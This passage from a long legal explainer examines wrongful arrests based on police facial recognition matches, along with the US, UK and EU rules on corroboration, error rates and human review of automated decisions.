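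Woodruff pointed to three omissions: her pregnancy, her tattoo and the fact that the lineup photograph was eight years old. Levy found no sign that Oliver knew about the pregnancy or the photograph's age when she applied for the warrant. Oliver had read a police record that mentioned the tattoo, but she had not seen it on the woman in the video. Levy reasoned that the tattoo might have faded or been out of view, and that leaving it out may have been careless but was not reckless.

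Woodruff also argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy answered that Woodruff had cited no law requiring an officer who knows of no evidence of innocence to keep investigating. The judge had to assess the warrant by what Oliver's sworn statement contained, not by what further work might have found. This protects officers from second-guessing, but it also leaves detectives with less to disclose when they do fewer checks.

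The court never decided whether the face search had undermined the warrant. The ACLU, which was not a party, argued in a brief that putting the software's look-alike in the lineup had tainted the victim's choice, leaving no probable cause. Levy found the group's points about the technology's limitations compelling. But Woodruff's side had told her it was not making that argument, and a judge normally decides only what the parties raise. The ruling therefore does not establish that a lineup built on a match is enough for probable cause.

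Levy added that Oliver would probably have won anyway because of qualified immunity, which protects individual officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier rulings had clearly established, usually in a case with similar facts. Nobody had shown Levy such a case about face recognition. She did not decide the issue either, so the next person arrested this way cannot cite her ruling to show that the right was clearly established.

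The law on plate readers is more developed. In *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), the Ninth Circuit denied immunity to officers who had made a high-risk stop of a vehicle they suspected was stolen. The court relied partly on *Green*, which had already put officers on notice that they could be liable for such stops.

Woodruff's lawyer, Ivan Land, told Michigan Public (2025) that he planned to appeal. He said Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling, but the two sides had not agreed.

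### Evidence found after the mistake

A person facing charges can also ask the court to exclude what the police found. The Supreme Court limited this remedy in *Herring v. United States* (2009). An Alabama investigator asked whether there was a warrant for Bennie Herring's arrest, and a clerk in a neighbouring county found one in her computer records. Officers arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. The warrant had been recalled five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database.

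The Court voted five to four to let prosecutors use the evidence. Courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and the majority thought that excluding it over one careless mistake by someone far removed from the arrest would deter too little to make up for losing the evidence. Reckless or systemic errors could still justify exclusion.

Prosecutors can use *Herring* to defend an arrest that began with a software error, but the comparison is weaker when police know that their tool makes mistakes. San Francisco trained officers to check alerts because its plate reader sometimes misread plates. An officer who skips that check makes his own mistake at the scene, whereas the officer in *Herring* relied on a clerk in another county.

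Police may also fail to tell a judge that they used the software, as in a murder case in Ohio. After someone shot Blake Story in Cleveland in February 2024, police sent surveillance video to a regional intelligence centre, which ran it through Clearview AI's face recognition software. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that police identified the suspect, Qeyeon Tolbert, only with the help of that search. Their application for a warrant to search his apartment, where officers found a gun, did not mention it.

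In January 2025 Judge Richard McMonagle excluded the evidence. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, he compared the match to information from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause alone. The magistrate who signed this warrant did not know about the software match, and so could not question its reliability as a magistrate could question an informant's.

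In September 2025, the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed McMonagle's order in *State v. Tolbert* and sent the case back. Bloomberg Law's *Scrutinize Facial Recognition Tech in Warrant, Ohio Court Orders* explained that he had not properly stated his reasons. The ruling did not settle whether leaving out the face search made the warrant invalid. Prosecutors later appealed a second time, and the case was still before the appeals court in April 2026, when the ACLU filed its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

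### Maryland's 2024 statute

Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), in force since 1 October 2024, a face match may not be the sole basis for probable cause or for identifying someone. To establish either, the match must be "supported by additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification".

That sentence can be read in at least two ways. If the additional evidence must establish probable cause by itself, the match is only a lead and adds nothing to the grounds for arrest. If "independently obtained" just means that police got the evidence in a separate step, a lineup could count, even though police put the suspect in it because of the match.

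In August 2024 the ACLU of Maryland asked the state police to write a model policy, as the statute required, that ruled out the second reading. It proposed copying Detroit's rule on lineups and pointed out that in most of the known wrongful arrests, officers had been warned that a match was only a lead and made the arrest anyway. In Maryland, transit police asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer to confirm a match, and he wrongly did so. A probation officer knows the person well, but he too was looking at a picture that the software had chosen for its resemblance.

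The state police did not take up the suggestion. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the model policy, repeats the statute's words about additional evidence without defining them. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU called it a "book report on state law" in Government Technology's *Safeguards Absent in Maryland Facial Recognition Policy*. Charles Sydnor, a state senator who co-sponsored the statute, described the policy as a minimum that local departments could build on.

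Scott Shellenberger, Baltimore County's chief prosecutor, helped negotiate the statute and defended it in Government Technology's *Maryland Policy Will Dictate Police Use of Facial Recognition*. He called face recognition the modern equivalent of showing witnesses books of mugshots, which police did for decades without any such law. Mugshot books could also lead witnesses to innocent look-alikes, but a witness can look through only a few hundred photographs, while software can search millions. The larger the collection, the more closely the best innocent match is likely to resemble the person police are looking for.

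Montgomery County's police went further and, like Detroit, barred detectives from putting the photograph that the search returned into a lineup. Woodruff's case suggests that this does little, because Detroit police had used a different photograph of her in the lineup and the victim still picked her.

The statute gives defendants more protection after they are charged. Prosecutors must disclose that police used face recognition, name the system and databases, and hand over any results that led to further investigation. They can never use a match as evidence at trial. If police break the limits on how they may search, for example by running a search for a crime not on the statute's list, the court must exclude the result and the evidence that came from it, subject to some of the usual exceptions.

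However, that penalty applies to violations of "this section", and the sole-basis rule is in a different section. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024) says the penalty covers any violation of the bill, but a court would start with the statute's words. A defendant whose arrest rested on a match and a doubtful lineup would probably have to argue that police lacked probable cause.

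Anyone may sue a Maryland police agency to make it comply with the statute, whereas only the parties to the Detroit settlement can enforce that agreement. But the statute provides no damages, so a wrongly arrested person who sues under it could get a court order protecting others but no money for their own time in jail.

### Indiana, Massachusetts and California

The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) bars police who have used the technology to identify a suspect from holding a lineup unless they have other evidence "to support a belief that the suspect committed the crime". This closes the gap in Maryland's wording, although the other evidence could be quite weak. If police break the rule, the defendant may use the violation to support a claim that the witness was mistaken. That helps defendants who go to trial, but not people who spend months in jail before prosecutors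 drop the charges.

Massachusetts bars police from running face recognition on moving video. The ban protects people from tracking but does not limit what police may do with a match from a still image. California's AB 1814 offered the strongest remedy of the four because it included damages for violations.

### Kimberlee Williams

Kimberlee Williams, whose case is separate from those of Robert and Trevis Williams, lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. In December 2019 someone impersonated a customer at a bank in Potomac, Maryland, and withdrew money from the customer's account. According to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, the bank's investigator sent a picture of the thief to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the picture through face recognition and suggested Williams. The bank gave her name to detectives in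 three Maryland counties, but told only the Montgomery County detectives that it had come from face recognition.

An ACLU letter to Montgomery County's police (2026) describes what happened next. One detective wrote in an email that he did not know how the bank had identified Williams and would need "a separate verification". Another compared the bank's pictures with her old arrest photographs, decided they showed the same woman and applied for charges. He told the court that the bank's investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect" and cited an earlier arrest in Oklahoma for writing bad checks, but did not mention the software. Police did not check whether she had been in Maryland, although public Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma.

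In June 2021 Williams was with her daughter, who was delivering food to a military base in Oklahoma, when guards checked her ID and found the Maryland warrant. She spent 23 days in jail in Oklahoma and three months in jail in Montgomery County. Prosecutors dropped the Montgomery County case in October, but officers then moved her to a jail in Prince George's County, because two other counties had charged her based on the same identification. Prosecutors dropped the last charges in December, after she had spent six months in jail.

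The ACLU argues that she could have sued for malicious prosecution. Her case looks stronger than Woodruff's, because the detective knew about the face search and left it out, and a colleague had already questioned the identification. But the time limit for suing has passed. An arrested person can easily miss the deadline if the charging papers do not mention that police relied on a face match. In April 2026 the ACLU asked the three police departments for an apology and new rules. It wants them to stop relying on face searches by outside organisations, and to stop treating an officer's or witness's comparison of faces as independent evidence.

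Maryland's statute came too late for Williams, and it might not have protected her. Bank fraud is not on the list of crimes for which police may run a search, but the statute covers only software used "by or at the direction of a law enforcement agency". If a private investigator on the email list ran the search for the bank, the statute may not apply. If it does apply, a trained person must verify the match, but that person might just compare the same two faces again. Williams's lawyer would have learned about the software through the required disclosure, but only after she was charged. The statute does not require police to tell the judge about the software when they seek a warrant.

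The table applies the Maryland and Indiana rules to three arrests that happened before either law existed.

| What police added to the match | Maryland's 2024 statute | Indiana's 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Porcha Woodruff: the victim's choice in a lineup | Depends on whether a lineup is "independently obtained" evidence | Bars the lineup without other evidence against her |
| Alonzo Sawyer: his probation officer's identification | Depends on whether that identification is "independently obtained" evidence | May not apply, because the rule covers lineups |
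| Kimberlee Williams: a detective's own comparison of photographs | May not apply to a search arranged by a bank | Does not apply, because police held no lineup |

The ACLU of Maryland said in April 2026 that it knew of 14 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested because of face recognition, up from at least seven in August 2024. The increase does not show that these arrests are becoming more common, because cases are counted when they become public, which for Williams was almost five years after the arrest.

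The true number is probably higher, because New York's Legal Aid Society alone knows of seven cases, which would be half of the ACLU's national total if the ACLU had counted them all.

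## England and Wales: facial recognition and the officer's own suspicion

A warrant signed by a magistrate protected the Detroit detective who had Porcha Woodruff arrested. Police in England and Wales make most arrests without a warrant, so the courts look instead at the arresting constable, who must personally have reasonable grounds for suspecting that person. This threshold is low, and a face match alone might sometimes meet it. Police policy is probably stricter than the law here, and it is the main safeguard against arrests based on a match alone.

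### What the arresting officer must know

The rule comes from *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), a Northern Irish case decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. A superior officer had told a constable that Gerard O'Hara was involved in a murder and ordered the constable to arrest him. The judges unanimously held that an order alone does not give a constable reasonable grounds for suspicion, whatever the rank of the person who gives it. The constable needs some basis for the instruction, such as an informer's report, as Paul Magrath explained in his law report for The Independent, *Officer had reasonable grounds for arrest of suspect* (1996).

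O'Hara still lost, because his barrister had chosen not to question the constable about the details of the briefing. The trial judge inferred from thin evidence that the constable had heard enough to have reasonable grounds for suspecting O'Hara.

In *The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Mohamed Raissi* (2008), Sir Anthony Clarke set out for the Court of Appeal the three questions that a court asks about such an arrest. The court asks whether the officer actually suspected the person, whether a reasonable person who knew what the officer knew at that moment would have done so, and, if so, whether the decision to arrest was rational. A detective had arrested Raissi on suspicion of terrorism ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and police held him for four and a half days. The trial judge found that the detective lacked reasonable grounds. The Court of Appeal agreed that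 an officer cannot justify an arrest by saying that a superior probably had more information and did not share it.

The officer's information can still be second-hand, anonymous or wrong, and it need not be enough to take a case to trial. Clarke accepted that police had once arrested several people for an offence that only one of them could have committed. If police may arrest four people for a crime with one culprit, their average chance of guilt is at most one in four.

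An officer who is told only that the computer has flagged someone is in much the same position as a constable who is given only an order. If the officer has compared the two pictures and read why police want the person, they know where the information came from and may well have reasonable grounds. The officer doesn't need to understand the algorithm, but should know how often it is wrong. A sincere belief that the software never makes mistakes would be enough to show that the officer suspected the person, but it would not make the suspicion reasonable.

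A wrongly arrested person also starts from a better position in England and Wales than Woodruff did. English law treats every imprisonment as unlawful until the person responsible justifies it, so the police must prove that they had reasonable grounds, whereas Woodruff had to prove that a detective had misled a magistrate.

### From the camera to the officer

Officers using live facial recognition face these questions within seconds. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), which covers most of London, has used it since 2016. Judges Holgate and Farbey describe the Met's current policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026).

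Before each deployment, officers compile a watchlist. For a crime hotspot, it can include people suspected of relevant offences, people wanted by the courts, and people under court orders that they can be arrested for breaking. The lists held 15,537 people on average in the first eight months of the policy. Police must delete each list within 24 hours.

A camera, usually on a van, films people as they walk through a marked-out area. The software turns each face into a set of numbers, compares it with every entry on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If any score reaches the threshold, the software raises an alert. Otherwise it deletes the numbers at once, and the operator sees only a blurred face.

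Specially trained officers then compare the two images and decide whether the match is plausible. They must consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused a false alert. Under the policy an alert must not lead automatically to an approach, but the "general expectation" is that officers will speak to the person, so they need a reason only if they decide not to.

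Under a separate rule on arrest, officers should not treat an alert "as providing sufficient grounds by itself for arrest, search or detention", and should make enough further enquiries to satisfy themselves that they have grounds. The alert still counts towards those grounds.

The rule has an exception for people who do not cooperate. An officer who honestly believes that arresting or detaining such a person cannot wait for further checks may act first and check as soon as is practicable. People in England and Wales generally do not have to answer an officer's questions in the street, so an innocent person who walks away could trigger the exception. The law would still require the officer to have reasonable grounds for suspicion, and without further checks those grounds might consist of little more than the alert.

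Even a correct alert only identifies the person. That may be enough to arrest someone wanted on a warrant, because a court has already ordered the arrest, but someone under another kind of court order may be doing nothing wrong by walking down the street. In August 2026, cameras at Manchester's Caribbean Carnival raised 34 alerts, all of them correct according to the police, and only 11 led to arrests. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* reports that the other alerts included matches to registered sex offenders, whose conditions officers checked, and to people who allegedly carried knives.

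### Shaun Thompson and the High Court

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of violence, walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge station. The software matched him to his brother, whom a court wanted for breaching bail. The brother was on bail over an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list. They questioned him anyway and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he showed them a photograph of his passport on his phone and they looked at police records on his brother.

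The human check partly worked, because the officers saw that the match might be wrong. But they did not end the stop, and Thompson had to show that he was somebody else. An officer can have doubts and still reasonably suspect someone, so the threatened arrest might have been lawful. No court decided whether it was. The Met agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and he withdrew his claim about the stop.

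By then the Met had reviewed its policy and, in September 2024, published the current one. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, also challenged that policy, arguing that it left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras. The European Convention on Human Rights requires a public body that interferes with private life to act "in accordance with the law", which means under published rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

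The Court of Appeal had already ruled against the police on this ground in *Bridges* (2020). It found South Wales Police's rules inadequate on who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required", and no document set criteria for choosing locations.

The Met's policy allows police to use facial recognition cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and infrastructure, and where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be nearby. Each situation has its own watchlist rules. To find crime hotspots, analysts divide London into hexagons with 200-metre sides, score them by the amount, harm and frequency of crime, and select the highest-scoring quarter in each police area.

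Thompson and Carlo replied that such rules hardly limited anything. Their expert, the mathematical modeller Martin Utley, first estimated that hotspots and the routes to them covered 85 per cent of the Met's territory, and later put the figure at 62 per cent when he counted only roads and paths. The Met's analysts calculated that the places inside hotspots where a camera could stand made up 7.6 per cent of London.

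In April 2026, Holgate and Farbey ruled for the police on every ground. They thought the dispute over percentages irrelevant, because the size of the area a rule covers does not determine whether the rule is clear. That is a sound answer to Thompson and Carlo's question, but it means the ruling places no limit on how much of London the police may scan. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras because that would mean speculating about the future, although the Met had recently installed some in Croydon. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the Met now plans fixed cameras in the West End and Soho.

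The challenge did not cover whether the use of the cameras was proportionate or discriminatory. The legal commentator William Page writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. One is whether an alert can give an officer reasonable suspicion. The judges quoted the Met's rule against arresting on an alert alone, but nobody had asked them whether officers follow it.

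Carlo said in evidence that she had seen officers stop people for covering their faces near the cameras. She said one officer accepted that covering their faces was legal but called it suspicious. The judges excluded her statement because the case did not cover how police applied the policy. If her account is right, the cameras can lead to a stop without any alert. Thompson and Carlo planned to appeal.

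### The error rate for the person stopped

Police usually report false alerts as a share of all the faces they scan. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Met counted 10 false alerts among more than three million faces scanned between September 2024 and September 2025, or about one in 300,000. This is the useful rate for someone deciding whether to walk past a facial recognition van.

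A person stopped after an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. POST reports 2,077 alerts for 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, so about one in 200 was wrong. That rate is about 1,400 times the error rate per face scanned, although both count the same mistakes.

Police in Western Australia, who use the same make of software, scanned more than 900,000 faces in a trial and got 209 alerts. If eight of those alerts were wrong, the error rate would be about 0.0009 per cent as a share of faces scanned, but 3.8 per cent as a share of alerts.

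| Police force and period | False alerts as a share of faces scanned | False alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Met, January to 10 September 2024 | 0.003% | 2.1% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | 0.0002% | 100% |

The British Transport Police, which polices the railways, scanned more than 500,000 faces at busy London stations and got one alert, which was false. Its error rate was lower than the Met's per face but 100% per alert. One alert is too few to judge the software by, but the result does show that the error rate per alert depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. If the Met had scanned the same number of people but only a hundredth as many had been on its watchlist, it would have had about 21 correct alerts and the same 10 false ones, so nearly one alert in three would have been wrong.

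Longer watchlists also increase the risk of false alerts, because each extra entry is another chance of a mistake. In a 2023 test of the Met's software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, about one face in 60,000 set off a false alert with a list of 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 with a list of 10,000. In the first eight months of its new policy, the Met scanned 1.7 million faces against lists of more than 10,000 people. At the laboratory's rate it would have had at least 285 false alerts, but it had no more than 12. The Met had raised its threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 in July 2024, which probably explains some of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because the false alert rate on the street was already only one in 33,435 in the period covered by the first row of the table, and the threshold was still 0.60 for most of that period.

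Some of the police figures also measure how well officers check alerts. Between January and 10 October 2025 the Met had 12 false alerts, and officers did not approach the person in four of them. Comparing the images caught at most those four mistakes, because officers may have lost sight of some of the people in the crowd. The Met says that no false alert in the year to September 2025 led to an arrest, so later face-to-face checks seem to have caught the rest.

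Eight of the 10 people in the Met's count for that year were black. A Met witness told the High Court that the laboratory test had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. Ten is a small number, but even if half of the people passing the cameras had been black, chance would produce eight or more of the 10 only about one time in 18. The watchlist could also be a cause. If it contains a disproportionate number of black people, a black passer-by has more chances of resembling somebody on it, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

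About 199 in every 200 alerts in London are correct, so an officer there probably has reasonable grounds to think that the person is the one on the list. There is still a case for requiring a further check, because the person is present and can often clear up a mistake in minutes, as Thompson did. The officer also cannot tell from the average whether this alert is one of the rare mistakes, such as one that has flagged the wanted man's brother.

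### Searches after the crime

Retrospective facial recognition gives the suspect no such chance to clear things up on the spot. Police compare an image from a security camera, phone or social media with those in the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, and an operator passes any possible match to the investigating officer. Police make more than 300,000 of these searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

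The match may then pass to another officer, who makes the arrest, and warnings can be lost along the way. The operator knows that the image was blurred and that the software offered several candidates, but the investigator may receive only one name, and the arresting officer may hear only that colleagues have identified the suspect from video. Under *O'Hara*, the court considers what was in the arresting officer's mind, and officers may generally rely on what colleagues tell them. An officer who hears "we have identified him" therefore has a better defence than one who hears "the software found a possible match", even though the evidence is the same.

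Police arrested Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 after a false match. Big Brother Watch says they held him for nine hours, and also cites a roofer from Harlesden, in north-west London, whom police took to court. Thompson's stop ended once he proved who he was, but that would not have helped Choudhury, because police had his name right and were wrong to link him to the crime. A suspect in that position needs police to check where he was at the time of the crime.

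The rule that an arrest must be necessary gives suspects some protection. If the offence is weeks old and police know the suspect's address, they can often make enquiries or invite him to an interview first. A lawyer can then argue that the arrest was unnecessary even if the suspicion was reasonable.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published a government-commissioned inspection of retrospective facial recognition searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know that results were "intelligence rather than evidence", and that some acted on a match without corroborating it well enough. Inspectors also found a few cases in which officers took steps they should not have taken because they trusted a match too much. Staff had also searched with blurred images and images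 showing several faces.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published a survey of the database's users at the same time. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. The 779 respondents were 13 per cent of eligible users and may not be representative. But the officers who make the arrests are unlikely to understand the system better than the people with access to it.

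Users who make this mistake are confusing the standard for arrest with the standard for conviction. A match is not identification evidence that a court could use to convict, but it can help to justify an arrest, because suspicion can rest on information that would not be enough at trial. Telling officers that a match is "only intelligence" therefore does not forbid them to arrest on it. The rule against doing so is the instruction to corroborate first, which some investigators were not following.

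Police chiefs have relied heavily on that instruction. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that, at the threshold then in use, the national database's algorithm returned more false matches for some demographic groups. The chiefs' national council raised the threshold, which reduced both false and correct matches. Later the same month, after officers complained, it lowered the threshold again. A lower threshold is defensible if investigators reliably reject the extra false matches. A government summary of later tests, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, made a similar argument, citing police confidence that training and established practice protected the public from the bias. The inspection and the survey are evidence that this confidence is misplaced. Inspectors could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

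The inspectors saw value in the searches because officers can get a possible name in seconds instead of comparing images by hand, and police have less need to publish pictures of suspects in the media. But forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their results, partly because they kept too few records. Two forces made more than 25,000 searches each in a year, while several made fewer than 1,000.

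### Audits and the planned statute

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, has audited police use of facial recognition with the forces' consent. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* found that forces had generally identified a lawful basis for their work and took care not to use more data than they needed in live deployments, but that their compliance was inconsistent.

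Auditors rated Greater Manchester Police "reasonable" for live facial recognition but only "limited" for retrospective searches, because the force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined staff roles. Essex Police found possible problems with accuracy and bias and paused its live deployments before the audit began, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The regulator made 107 recommendations across the five audits, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. An audit of the Met was due later in 2026.

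These audits examine how police handle data, including whether forces keep photographs too long, but not whether an officer had grounds for a particular arrest. British data-protection law restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but that restriction will not usually apply to an officer's decision to arrest.

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, made 16 recommendations. By the middle of 2027, it wants every force to have a policy on retrospective searches, the College of Policing to add guidance on them to national investigator training, and the Home Office to consider legislation and require a statutory code of practice. By the end of 2027, it wants independent oversight of all police facial recognition, a new national system and mandatory training.

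The government had already begun work on a statute. In December 2025 the Home Office opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* explains that a new regulator would absorb and extend the work of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. The biometrics part of the commissioner's post had recently been vacant for almost a year. Big Brother Watch expects the legislation to come in a Police Reform Bill, and says there may be a place for retrospective searches if the law limits them as it limits the use of DNA and fingerprints.

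A statute could specify which crimes justify a search, which photographs police may keep and who inspects the records, and still leave arrests governed by *O'Hara*. To change how officers make arrests, Parliament would have to turn the instruction to corroborate a match into a legal condition of arrest. A person arrested on a match alone could then sue for false imprisonment on that ground, without having to dispute the software's accuracy.

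## European law against decisions made solely by machine

EU law requires member states to forbid police decisions that harm a person and rest solely on a machine, a limit that British police follow mainly as policy. The EU's AI Act adds further rules, some of which have applied since 2025. Nearly all of these rules depend on the word "solely". A police force that puts one person between the software and the arrest can argue that they do not apply, so it matters how much that person has to do.

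### Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive

The general rule is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive. It covers the personal data that police and prosecutors use to prevent, investigate and punish crime. As a directive, it required governments to write its contents into national law by 6 May 2018, so an officer in France or Poland answers to a French or Polish statute.

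Under Article 11, countries must prohibit any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them. An arrest has an adverse legal effect because it takes away the person's liberty. The ban also covers decisions that significantly affect someone without changing their legal rights, such as putting a man on a list for patrols to watch, if officers then question him every week.

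As an exception to the prohibition, EU or national law may authorise such a decision if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to have a person intervene on behalf of the police force. Article 11 alone would let a parliament allow a machine to order arrests, as long as the person arrested could then ask for a human to review the case. Such a statute would probably still fail, because the European Convention on Human Rights requires reasonable suspicion before police arrest someone for an offence.

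Article 11 is stricter about sensitive data, which includes biometric data that identifies a person, such as a face image that software has processed. A solely automated decision may use such data only if suitable measures protect the person's rights. Profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of sensitive data, such as race or health, is always unlawful.

### The AI Act's rules for police

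The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It regulates the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them.

Chapter II of the Act prohibits AI systems that predict whether a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling or on the person's character traits. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates someone's personal aspects, such as their finances, behaviour or movements. The preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of what such a prediction might use. A program that labels a man a likely burglar solely because of his age, debts and address is therefore unlawful.

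The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's part in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. If police have found the man's fingerprints at a burglary, they may use software to help judge whether he was involved. An officer who merely approves the first program's prediction adds no such fact, so the approval alone should not exempt the program from the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that studies data protection, notes that the ban leaves other kinds of crime forecasting lawful. A forecast of which streets will have the most burglaries next week, for example, makes no prediction about any one person.

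The same chapter restricts what the Act calls real-time remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. Police may use it in public places only for a few aims, including searches for missing people and for victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking. *Article 5*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also lets them use it against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Ordinary theft is not on the list. The country must also have passed a law permitting the use.

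A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, after finding that it is necessary and limited in time, area and the people it targets. In an emergency police may start first, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. London's police, whom the Act does not bind, would struggle to meet these conditions in their present deployments, since their long watchlists include some people whom courts want for lesser offences.

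Even an authorised search cannot justify an arrest by itself, because the Act forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect that is based "solely on the output" of the real-time system. Unlike Article 11 of the Directive, this rule has no exception for national laws that authorise such decisions.

The rules for searches of recorded images are looser. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, requires police to get authorisation within 48 hours when they search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They need no authorisation when they use the software to initially identify a possible suspect, if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception probably covers the most common kind of police search. In the Detroit watch theft, for instance, officers wanted to identify the thief from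 a video.

Article 26 also forbids searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one, or a missing person. The sole-output rule covers these searches too, including those that need no authorisation. Police must record each use in the case file and report on their searches every year.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. For remote face identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Article 26 requires overseers to have the training, support and authority to do the job.

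The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. There is a reasonable case for an exception when officers are looking for a kidnapped child and only one trained examiner is on duty. But as written, a legislature could exempt every police search, including a search for a shoplifter that could wait a week. Even where the rule applies, both people may be judging the same two pictures, which was the weakness of Detroit's three signatures.

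### What "solely" means

The rules use "solely" in two senses. Article 11 of the Directive is mainly about whether a human took a real part in the decision, while the AI Act's rules on face identification are about what the decision is based on. Suppose a detective spends an hour deciding whether to arrest a man, with only the software's match as evidence. The arrest may satisfy Article 11 because a human made the decision, but on a plain reading it breaks the AI Act's rule because it is still based solely on the software's output.

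EU data protection authorities have long held that token human involvement does not stop a decision from being solely automated. Their 2018 guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. As a working definition, then, a decision is solely automated unless someone with the information, time and authority to reject the machine's output has considered whether to do so.

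The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of the calculation but kept the weighting secret. It argued that it only supplied information, and that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions.

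The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not get an explanation from anyone, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would not have made a decision.

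Police work can be divided in the same way. A central unit runs a face search, and an officer elsewhere makes the arrest without knowing how the unit reached its result. If officers arrested almost everyone the unit named, a court could treat the match as the decision. However, in SCHUFA the Court of Justice was interpreting the GDPR, which does not govern police work on crime. The Directive's wording is nearly the same, so the reasoning probably applies there too, but a police force could argue that its officers, unlike banks, must have their own grounds for suspicion. A person challenging an arrest would also need to know how many matches lead to arrests, a figure that Detroit's police, for example, do not have.

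The court's June 2022 ruling on air passenger data concerned policing directly. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged the law under which airlines send passenger details to a government unit. The unit's software compares those details with police databases and with preset criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. According to Commission figures, individual review found that at least five of every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been wrongly matched.

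The judges let the system continue on strict conditions. Staff must review each match individually by non-automated means before passing it on, using objective criteria that show whether the person may really be involved in serious crime, and must keep records of the review. If the human and machine results differ, police must prefer the human one. The judges also ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria, partly because nobody could then explain why it had flagged a passenger, and the passenger would have difficulty challenging the result.

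The ruling binds the passenger units and the police who act on their results. It does not directly cover a face search after a robbery, because much of it interprets a separate directive on passenger data. But the judges also relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies whenever police act under EU data law, so lawyers could cite the ruling to argue for similar reviews of face matches. It is a better guide than SCHUFA to what a police reviewer must do, though SCHUFA is more useful for judging when a person has too little influence on a decision.

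### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

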